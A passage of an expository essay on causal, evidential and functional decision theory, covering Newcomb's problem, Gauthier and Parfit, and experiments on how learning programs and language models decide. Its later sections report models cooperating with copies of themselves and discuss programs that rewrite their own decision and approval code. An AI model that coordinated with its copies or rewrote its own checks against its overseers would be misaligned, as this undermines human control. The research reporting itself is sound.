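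Gauthier therefore thinks the player should drink the toxin. He points out that she would gladly spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight, if this would convince the scholar. Deciding to drink and then drinking gets her the same million without the uncomfortable night. The objector can accept this and still maintain that the drinking itself is irrational.

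In his 1994 account, Gauthier argues that an agent should honour a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than it would have been without the commitment. It isn't enough that the agent might gain by being disposed to honour it. The farmer who returns help passes this test, because he got his own crops in. An agent that carries out a failed threat usually doesn't, because the threat achieved nothing and carrying it out makes the agent worse off. Gauthier here gives up his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence, in which he argued that if it was rational to make a threat, it could be rational to carry it out.

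The test has a price, as one of his own examples shows. Suppose there is an 80% chance that exchanging help is worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance that it is worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. A promise to return help whatever happens is worth

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

But if the farmer is unlucky, the test permits him to break his word. His neighbour gets 10 if he helps and receives help in return, 0 if he helps and receives none, and 9 if he doesn't help. So he expects only 8 from helping a farmer who follows the test, and he refuses. The farmer gets 5 when he could have expected 6.4. A consequentialist agent choosing a procedure in advance would want one that makes it keep its word even when this turns out badly. Gauthier partly makes up for this by letting agents adopt general policies. If a firm gains overall from always retaliating against price cuts, it can be rational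 to retaliate even when the particular retaliation loses money.

### Rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues against the theory that each person's supremely rational aim is for his own life to go as well as possible, and that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. For some people this theory is "indirectly self-defeating", because trying to achieve the aim makes them achieve it less well. Parfit sets aside people who merely miscalculate. The stranded driver makes no mistakes but still does worse than a trustworthy person would.

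Parfit denies that the theory thereby condemns itself. Under the theory, the driver should become trustworthy if he can. If he could have done so and didn't, he spends the night in the desert because he didn't follow the theory, as when a patient dies after refusing to move to the healthier climate his doctor recommended. The theory still implies that once he has become trustworthy and got home, paying is irrational.

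Parfit argues that any plausible theory of rationality must sometimes recommend becoming irrational. His example is based on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on strategy. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one. If the man gives him the gold, the robber will probably kill them all anyway, to stop them from identifying his car. The man swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber's best option is to flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

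Gauthier replied that the man's crazy behaviour is useful, since it convinces the robber, and so is rational on any view. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, therefore changes the case so that the behaviour serves no purpose, because the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If acts are rational whenever they result from an advantageous disposition, as Gauthier's earlier work implied, then burning the manuscripts is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

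In his other main example, two men are on a desert island. The first has a bomb and a fixed disposition to carry out his threats, which lets him enslave the second. The second man then makes himself into someone who ignores threats whatever the consequences, and since neither man can hide his dispositions, the threats stop. Later, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Should the second man ignore the threat and die?

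Parfit considers what Gauthier could say.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if | The islander | The driver who has arrived home |
|---|---|---|
| it was reasonable to acquire it | ignores the threat and dies | pays |
| there is still reason to think that acquiring it made one's life go better | hands over the coconut, unless the disposition has already saved his life | pays |
| there is reason to think that having it now makes one's life go better | hands over the coconut | keeps the money |

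Gauthier at first accepted that the islander should die, then moved to the second rule. Parfit answers by supposing that the islander would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer. In that case, acquiring the disposition has made his life go better overall, so the second rule still implies that he should die for a coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The third rule avoids this result. But once the driver is home, he has no more use for trustworthiness unless he happens to be making another bargain, so the third rule no longer requires him to pay.

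Parfit also reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's original argument, which began with the self-interest theory, showed that this theory implies that people should believe Gauthier's, and concluded that Gauthier's is true. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, its implications don't support Gauthier's. The fact that people are better off believing Gauthier's theory doesn't show that it is true either. A demon might reward people for believing that only those who are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie act rationally, but the belief would still be false.

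Kagan's objection also limits what a causal agent's wish to switch can show. If CDT is the correct standard, the wish doesn't show that one-boxing on Friday is rational, and if CDT is incorrect, the fact that it recommends switching is no evidence for the replacement. The argument from the wish to switch therefore needs a further premise, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that the correct theory will be self-recommending. Even with that premise, the argument counts against CDT without favouring FDT, since a causal agent would install Son-of-CDT instead.

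### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Lewis said that one-boxers get rich because the predictor reserves the riches for irrational people. Gibbard and Harper had made the same point about Newcomb's problem. If someone pays people to be irrational, irrational people will do well, but we can't infer from their success what is rational. This remains the standard reply to the objection that agents who follow causal decision theory end up poor.

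Yudkowsky and Soares object that the reply assumes what it needs to prove, that one-boxing is irrational. They agree that some games are unfair to good reasoners, such as a game like Upsilon's that rewards only alphabetical choice. But those games reward a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor cares only which option the player will take, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, for whatever reason.

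They also use binding commitments to argue that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking case, to which two-boxers often compare it. A causal agent would eagerly commit to taking a single box if asked before the prediction, but she would turn down a commitment not to smoke offered before the cancer spreads. One-boxing therefore can't be irrational merely because it resembles giving up smoking. A two-boxer can accept this, because the argument concerns what the agent should do before the prediction, while the dispute is about what she should do after it.

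In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell quotes Yudkowsky's principle that a rational agent never ends up envying someone else's "mere choices". Yudkowsky allows that such an agent may envy someone's genes if a predictor rewards genes, but he holds that a two-boxer who envies a one-boxer envies only the one-boxer's choice. Chappell replies that the two-boxer envies the one-boxer's disposition, not the choice. The two-boxer would most like to have that disposition when the predictor looks and then unexpectedly take both boxes.

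An accurate predictor makes it very unlikely that someone will be predicted to take one box and then take both. The farmer is in the same position, since he can't make a single plan to promise sincerely and then break the promise. This explains why nobody can plan to get $1,001,000, but it doesn't settle what someone should do if she has already been predicted to take one box and finds, to her surprise, that she can take both.

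### A causal argument for one-boxing

Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, accepts CDT and thinks that causal theorists have been applying it to the wrong model. He spent decades as a convinced two-boxer, but came to think that complaining about rewards for irrationality must be a poor kind of rationality. In the usual model, the player's act affects only her winnings, and the prediction comes from elsewhere. Spohn adds the player's decision as a separate variable, which causes the act and may also cause the prediction:

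decision → act → winnings

decision → prediction → winnings

Every cause in this model comes before its effect. If the decision fully explains the connection between act and prediction, a decision to take one box causes a one-box prediction 99% of the time. The causal calculation then gives the same expected payoffs as the evidential one, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. A causal agent that ranks decisions this way takes one box without replacing CDT.

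Spohn doesn't accept evidential reasoning in general. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he says that people who want to smoke should smoke. But if the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he says that a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. He distinguishes the cases by whether the agent's own decision or desire produces the bad result.

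Spohn's account fits the toxin puzzle well. The scholar asks for a decision before midnight, and a player who has decided by then causes both the payment and the next morning's drinking. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. An ordinary causal agent can't do this, because it compares its options again each time it acts. An agent that can be decided in Spohn's sense has already given up part of what earlier sections called CDT, so he may be describing the result of switching procedures more than an alternative to switching.

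Spohn admits that Newcomb's problem is harder for him, because the player may first hear about the boxes on Friday, after the prediction has been made. He suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along without thinking about it, just as most people believe that no polar bears live in Africa without having considered the question. The predictor could then have noticed her consistent rationality. But this works only if it was rational to be committed to one-boxing, which depends in turn on her having been committed early enough. The model doesn't help a player who discovers on Friday that she has been a two-boxer all along, because nothing she decides then can affect what the predictor saw.

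### Carrying the switch through

An agent that keeps its old standard may find it hard to adopt the new procedure fully. The driver has to become someone who will pay, but his belief that paying is irrational may stop him. Parfit considers the possibility that people can't dispose themselves to do what they think irrational. They would then have to change their beliefs about rationality, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. The hypnotist would also have to make them forget the treatment, since nobody can keep a belief while remembering that he acquired it only because it was useful.

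Some people can do what they believe is irrational. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be good. She sometimes works until she collapses, and believes this is irrational because it makes her less happy. But she doesn't want to lose the desire, because she would be bored without it. She can overwork even though she thinks it irrational, because her desire to write well is stronger than her desire to be rational.

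A firm decision might sometimes be enough to give an agent a reason to carry it out. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, describes a modern Ulysses who will pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home. He would rather go home, but he expects to prefer the bar when his friends call out to him. He could bind himself by taking another route, but Verbeek thinks that Ulysses's decision to go home can also give him a reason to do so. Ulysses distrusts the judgement he will make outside the bar, and settles the matter while he can think clearly. An eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repulsive has no similar reason to resolve to avoid them for life, because he can expect the preferences he will have at sixteen to be right for that age.

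Distrust of this kind doesn't help the player who has to drink the toxin. In the morning she wants the same things as she did at midnight and has learned nothing new. Verbeek does say that plans are useful only if people don't reopen them without new information. But people leave plans alone mainly to save time and avoid mistakes, and she can quickly see that drinking will only make her ill.

The online essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* points out that how far people can bind themselves by resolve is an empirical question. It recommends a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. It compares this to deciding to get up early and then doing so despite not feeling like it in the morning. It leaves open whether anyone could keep such a commitment if it meant dying.

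A program that can rewrite itself avoids most of these difficulties because it can replace the code that makes the choice without having to persuade itself of anything. In the driver's position, it could install a routine that pays on arrival, and a stranger able to read the code would give it the ride. It could still keep an accurate record that paying is a loss by causal standards, as long as the new routine doesn't use that record. But it must also change the part that approves further rewriting. If that part still compares options by causal standards, it will restore the old routine as soon as the ride is over, and a stranger who reads the code carefully will foresee this.

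Such a program need not deliberate when it pays. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, says that agents who have bound themselves to one-boxing don't decide to take one box, because they blindly carry out a plan. He thinks nobody can rationally decide to one-box, though a rational agent might end up doing it. For someone studying how consequentialist agents behave, the difference between deciding and carrying out a plan matters only if it affects what the agent does in situations the plan didn't cover.

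### Criterion and procedure

Kate judges her acts by one standard but uses a different method to choose them. CDT can serve as a criterion of rightness, a decision procedure, or both. A person may accept CDT as a criterion and also think that nobody should build a machine that uses it as a procedure. A criterion is self-effacing if it tells agents not to use it as their decision procedure, so CDT is self-effacing whenever it recommends switching to another procedure.

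A critic and a defender of FDT argued about this distinction online. The critic said that philosophers who support CDT are mostly making a claim about the criterion, while the AI safety researchers who attack it are mostly talking about the procedure. If so, the attacks don't address what those philosophers are claiming. The critic compared CDT to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Many utilitarians advise against calculating the utility of each act, because the calculations take time and effort and because other people react badly to someone who reasons that way. Few philosophers think this refutes utilitarianism.

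The defender answered that he and his colleagues also care mainly about the criterion, and would be content with an agent that made FDT's choices by some other method. In his view, CDT is still in a worse position than a theory that recommends rules of thumb, because a causal agent has to stop following CDT even when it asks which rules to follow. The comparison with rules of thumb fits one of the two reasons for not calculating utilities better than the other. The time and effort of calculating are a problem only for limited reasoners, while a causal agent has reason to abandon CDT even if it calculates instantly and never errs. Other people's reactions could harm even a perfect calculator, which is closer to what happens with Newcomb's predictor.

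A utilitarian who normally follows rules can still calculate when the stakes are high and she has time, and she may do better as a result. The woman can't plan to use her criterion on Friday, because the predictor would have foreseen it. She has to stop using it completely, at least for choices of this kind.

### Bomb

The defender of FDT criticized CDT for not endorsing its own use. The critic replied that FDT violates a more important principle, that it is never rational to choose something one knows will make things worse. MacAskill's Bomb case tests which objection matters more.

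*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* describes a version in which the last person alive must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking Right sets off a glitter bomb, which will take her several hours to clean up. Taking Left would be harmless if the box were empty, but she can see a real bomb inside, and it will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right on seeing the bomb, and otherwise left the box empty. Its chance of error was one in a trillion trillion. She will never face another prediction.

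CDT and EDT both recommend Right, and FDT recommends Left. Let *c* be the cost of the cleaning and *B* the cost of burning to death. Before the prediction, the expected costs of the two policies are

Take Left even if there is a bomb: *B* × 10⁻²⁴

Take Right if there is a bomb: almost exactly *c*

The first policy is better unless *B* is more than a trillion trillion times *c*. A causal agent that could rewrite itself before the prediction would make the same comparison and install a program that takes Left.

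Demski defends FDT's answer by comparing the player to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then complains that taking it no longer looks rational. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that a procedure should do well across everything that could happen to an agent in that problem. Almost every agent that would take Left finds an empty box and avoids the cleaning.

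The comparison is imperfect because the gambler can no longer change his bet, while the player can still take Right and live. A defender of FDT will say that an agent that would take Right never really placed the bet, and that the predictor would have known. Both sides accept these facts. The critic thought that a principle against knowingly making things worse matters more than self-endorsement, but admitted that only his intuition supported this. The defender pointed out that an agent able to rewrite itself would want to abandon the critic's principle. The critic answered that this only shows that CDT is self-effacing, which he had already granted.

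Gauthier's 1994 test gives a different answer from FDT. If the player had made no commitment, the predictor would have expected her to take Right, and she would have spent a few hours cleaning. Keeping a commitment to take Left would leave her much worse off than that, so the test permits her to take Right.

### Schwarz's objections to FDT

Defenders of FDT often say that its followers do better overall. Schwarz devised Newcomb's Revenge to show that this depends on which predictors exist. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor puts the million in the opaque box only if she thinks the player would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. If the predictors are perfect, the results are as follows.

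| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer in the original problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxer in the original problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The one-boxer is $999,000 ahead in one game and $1,000,000 behind in the other. An agent that expected to play only these two games should therefore become a one-boxer only if at least slightly more than half of its games would be Newcomb's. Schwarz sees no reason to think that either game is more common, or that the Revenge is less fair. A commenter on his post disagreed on the first point, arguing that people constantly decide whether to trust one another with some advantage, and that hardly anyone punishes people for being trustworthy. Neither had data, though the commenter's description fits everyday life better.

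Schwarz raises further objections to functional decision theory (FDT) in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, because someone who would refuse is unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the blackmail has already happened. He accepts that an engineer building an agent might want it to refuse, and that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

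Another of his examples doesn't even favour FDT from the engineer's point of view. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, and he thinks that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he is glad to exist, so FDT recommends having them. He ends up with a worse life than a causal agent would have, and his own disposition doesn't make up for this, because his existence resulted from his father's disposition.

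Schwarz also proposes getting the advantages of FDT by changing what the agent wants. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two clones get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A causal agent who cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own will add the two together. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if the agent stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so she can stay silent without any new decision theory. Similarly, a causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission won't pay blackmail. But judged by its present values, an agent rarely has reason to make such a change if a narrower one is available, since it would go on caring about the clone in situations where doing so has no benefit.

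Schwarz had also refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. One complaint in his report concerns an acknowledged weak point of FDT, which is how to determine what would be different if an algorithm had a different output. FDT's output is a mathematical fact, and in ordinary mathematical reasoning anything follows from a falsehood. By that reasoning, if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Elsewhere, Schwarz suggests that an agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, which is at least possible.

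### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disputes are about facts that nobody yet knows, such as how often people and machines meet predictors that respond to their decision procedures, how many people could keep a resolution when doing so made them worse off, and whether a player who hears about the boxes on Friday had in some sense already decided.

Other disputes may be partly verbal. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement between academic philosophers and supporters of theories like FDT comes from using words such as "right" differently. The essay proposes that FDT's supporters stop calling the acts their theory recommends rational and say only that people should commit to them in advance. Gauthier once similarly said that "rationality" was a technical term in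 his dispute with Parfit. Parfit rejected this. He was asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense, and he thought Gauthier's view would be trivial if it merely stipulated a new sense.

To find out how much of the dispute is verbal, we can leave out the word "rational" and ask what the woman should do.

| The woman's situation | Advice by causal standards | Advice by FDT's standards |
|---|---|---|
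| Monday, before a prediction that will depend on her procedure | become a one-boxer | be a one-boxer |
| Friday, having switched in a way she can't undo | none, since she will take one box | take one box |
| Friday, having only just heard of the game | take both boxes | take one box |
| Friday, having switched, with an unexpected free chance to switch back | switch back and take both boxes | stay as she is |

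In the first two situations, the woman will do the same thing whichever side is right, and the sides disagree only about how to describe her act. In the other two, they give opposite advice, with $1,000 at stake. *Reframing* suggests that people almost never face such cases, because their earlier selves have rarely been predicted accurately enough for it to matter. That may be true of people today, but a program whose developers keep every earlier version of its code could face them regularly, as the system in Retro Blackmail does.

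## What learning programs, language models and people do

A causal agent that understood its situation would become a one-boxer on Monday, before the prediction is made, but would refuse to become one on Thursday, after it. Researchers have observed how learning programs, language models and people handle Newcomb-like problems, but most of their measurements don't test whether an agent would switch procedures. An agent that uses a procedure because someone trained it to, or that says it prefers one procedure to another, might still not compare the procedures available to it and replace its own.

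### Programs that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat acts that brought high rewards. The usual theory assumes the reward depends only on the situation and the act. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied cases where the reward also depends on the program's policy, meaning the probability with which it chooses each act.

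The paper's opening example is a self-driving car whose makers test it by having it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, when other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving will probably do better, because it prevents accidents. But once cars of this type always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer. The test measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

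The programs in the study keep an estimate *Q* of how much each act pays. In a game with a single choice, a program that takes act *a* and gets reward *r* changes its estimate to

new *Q*(*a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*a*) + α × *r*

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, a reward of 5 lowers an estimate of 14 to 13.1. The program usually takes the act with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries the others, but less and less often as it learns.

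In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The predictor reads the program's policy. If the program takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability *p*. The average rewards are then

One box: 10*p*

Both boxes: 10*p* + 5

Policy as a whole: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

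| Chance of one-boxing | Average reward when it takes one box | Average reward when it takes both | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a program starts by taking one box 90% of the time, and changes its policy slowly enough for its estimates to keep up. Its estimates approach 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so it takes both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often and both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays 5 higher. The program ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5, when it could have earned 10 by always taking one. A program that learns faster may go back and forth for a while, because its estimate for one-boxing stays high until it tries one-boxing again.

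Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program never stops trying every act, and its policy settles down, the policy must be "ratifiable". A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes is the best one available, given that the program is following that policy. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem. A program that stops experimenting could settle on one-boxing, but only because it never learns that two-boxing pays more.

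Some programs never settle on a policy. In the Damascus case where Death reads the policy, the best policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the only ratifiable one. A program that takes the act with the highest estimate, apart from occasional experiments, can't stay at one half. But another common type, whose probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, can learn to mix. In a version that made going to Aleppo less dangerous, simulated programs of this type reliably learned to go there two-thirds of the time, as they should, provided their randomness decreased slowly enough. Both types seem unable to settle in a form of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1, a loss scores −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the program. Bell and colleagues have not proved this, but in their simulations the programs kept cycling from one move to another.

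These programs act like causal agents in the policy-reading version of Newcomb's problem, although nobody gave them a notion of cause. They compare acts under the policy they are already following, so the prediction is the same for both acts. If the predictor instead forecast the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the program couldn't randomise unpredictably, one-boxing would usually bring the large prize and two-boxing usually wouldn't, so the same program would learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work on programs that assign values to whole policies. Those programs learn the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which here is one-boxing.

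None of the programs evaluates alternative learning rules. If anything, they move in the opposite direction from a causal agent that can rewrite itself, since the program in the example started close to one-boxing and learned to stop.

### A program that ranks whole policies

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that does compare policies (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It follows infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that have no good basis for assigning probabilities to some of their hypotheses. The agent judges each policy by its expected result under the least favourable of these hypotheses and picks the policy with the highest one. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent still counts what its policy would have earned in them. This is meant to keep its later choices consistent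 with its original plan, so the method resembles an updateless procedure.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes are $1 and $10, and a predictor with accuracy *a* reads the agent's policy. Switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing raises the average contents of the opaque box by $10 × (2*a* − 1) but gives up $1, so it increases the agent's average winnings if *a* is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy.

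But the programmers had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They compared it with causal and evidential agents only in writing, without running them. The worst-case rule makes no difference here either, because an agent that knows the whole set-up has only one hypothesis to consider. Any program that ranked policies by expected reward would have done equally well.

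Aryal and colleagues ran ordinary Bayesian agents for comparison in a different game. The agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also sometimes costs the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents start by assigning a probability to their world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case. The table gives the median regret, which is how much less an agent could expect to earn than one that knew everything about the world. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the machine that looked better at the time.

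| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent whose prior is badly wrong. When most worlds are safe, it does considerably worse than a Bayesian agent whose prior is right. The result matters for updateless agents because a poor prior can do them lasting harm. It doesn't show that any agent would choose to become infra-Bayesian, because the programmers made that choice.

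### What language models know and what they prefer

Large language models can discuss decision theories as well as act on them. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions, now called DTBench, that measures a model's skill in decision theory separately from its attitudes. The research organisation Epoch AI counts 407 skill questions, which have correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A model can therefore get full marks for skill by correctly working out what CDT recommends, even if it never endorses CDT. Random guessing would get 40% of the skill questions right.

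Oesterheld and colleagues found that more skilled models were more likely to take one box, as were models that did better on general tests of ability. The skill questions have since become easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, answered 98% of them correctly. Skill and non-causal answers are still linked in newer models, but the strength of the link varies by company. The dataset's creators put the correlation at 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's. Some of the link may therefore come from how a company trains its models, or from the text they are trained on, rather than from better reasoning.

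Researchers usually describe these answers as favouring EDT, but most of the questions can't distinguish EDT from FDT. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card* notes that Claude Opus 4.7 gives mostly evidential answers but says no when asked whether it endorses EDT. In a reply, Emery Cooper, who checked the dataset's answers, reviewed 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. Cooper thought EDT and FDT gave the same answer to 13 of them, and that only two clearly separated ordinary EDT from both FDT and updateless EDT.

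Some attitude questions also measure things other than a preference between CDT and EDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will follow CDT's recommendations more than EDT's, and the question is whether the assistant *must* warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The dataset counts this as a causal answer, but a model could favour EDT and still answer that the assistant has no duty to warn her.

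An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, asked seven leading models for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box. The tester then reduced the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001, and two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, changed to taking both. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

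Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Grok worked out roughly the same figures as DeepSeek but still took one box. The figures are the same for an agent choosing its policy before the prediction, so EDT and FDT also recommend taking both boxes. One-boxing is better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. The tester thought one-boxing made Grok the more principled of the two models, but a model that keeps taking one box when the predictor is 99% accurate may be repeating a familiar answer that no longer fits the problem.

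The tester also asked about the problem in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. All six models that answered said they would smoke. Together with one-boxing, this fits FDT, but it also fits an evidential agent that has already noticed its own craving. The tester asked each model only a few times, and the prompt's wording may have affected the answers.

### Models that meet similar models

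Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 says the company tests decision theory to understand how future AI systems may choose to interact with copies of themselves. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They had nine models play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, told each model how similar it was to the other player on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times.

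When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less often at higher scores.

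The score doesn't specify what the other player does when it doesn't match. If the score is the probability of a matching move, then with the payoffs in the earlier table, cooperation is better when the score is above 75%. Most of the models that calculated an expected value instead assumed that the other player would match them with probability *X* and otherwise defect. Cooperating then yields 2*X* and defecting yields 1, so cooperation is better when *X* is above 50%. The models' behaviour roughly fits these thresholds.

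The models' written reasoning also looks evidential. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons they gave, and found that they mostly cited their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. As the score rose, they argued more often that similar reasoners will make the same choice. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, even when the score was 100%.

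Other results suggest that the models were partly responding to the word "similar". In some games, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how another player will choose. An evidential agent should ignore such a score. Only two of the five models in this test, DeepSeek and Gemma, mostly ignored it, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Three models sometimes cooperated when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

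So a model can tend to cooperate with similar players without following EDT consistently. The experiment also doesn't test whether the models would replace their decision procedures, because a model that cooperates when given a figure of 80% and defects when given 20% may be applying the same procedure to different information.

### Training a model towards CDT

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports another experiment, which did change how a model decides. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. In one prompt, two market stall owners must each hold or cut their prices, and both owners are the same model reading the same instructions. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1.

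The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each one by its average payoff against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and weakened those that scored below it. Suppose 8 of the 16 cooperate. The grades are

Cooperate: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ −0.07

Defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

The average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. Defectors get the higher grade in every mixed group, even though a group of cooperators would earn 1 each and a group of defectors would earn nothing. This method adjusts the model's behaviour directly, without estimating a value for each act, so Bell and colleagues' proofs don't cover it. But it has the same flaw as the value-learning programs in Newcomb's problem, because it compares single acts while holding the rest of the policy fixed.

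The training also changed what Kimi says about decision theory in general. Across 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When the researchers asked Kimi 20 times about cooperating with a twin, it never called cooperation irrational before training and did so 18 times afterwards.

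This is the best evidence here that training can give a model a procedure along with opinions that support it. But the opinions depended on how the researchers asked. LessWrong is an online forum whose members mostly favour one-boxing and cooperating with copies. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model answered no all 20 times. They read its reasoning and found that it came to agree with the forum, as it reasoned, that cooperation is rational.

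The researchers stress that they chose a very simple environment to make the effect easy to detect, and that companies are unlikely to train their models this way. More realistic training with several agents might push only weakly towards CDT, and other training could reverse the effect. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both named FDT as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 samples, so their training, whatever it involved, did not leave them favouring CDT.

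Kimi did not switch procedures the way a consequentialist agent would, because the researchers chose the grading rule and the training changed the model without having it compare procedures. The change was also bad by the game's own payoffs. A causal agent about to be copied would have wanted to make itself cooperate, but this training made Kimi less cooperative.

### What people say they would do

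Philosophers lean towards two-boxing. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports figures from the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers. In the 2020 survey, about 39% chose both boxes, more than chose any other answer. In another, about 31% chose both boxes, 21% chose one, and 47% gave some other answer, so many of them hadn't taken a side.

The general public divides about evenly on Newcomb's problem. Nozick found the same split among his friends and students, and each half thought the other was being silly. Larger surveys tend to find slightly more one-boxers than two-boxers. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 LessWrong members, however, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing.

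The difference between LessWrong and the philosophers could mean that argument changes people's minds, that people adopt the views of those around them, or that each group attracts people who already agree with it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations. Data on how many people changed their answer after studying the problem, and in which direction, would help.

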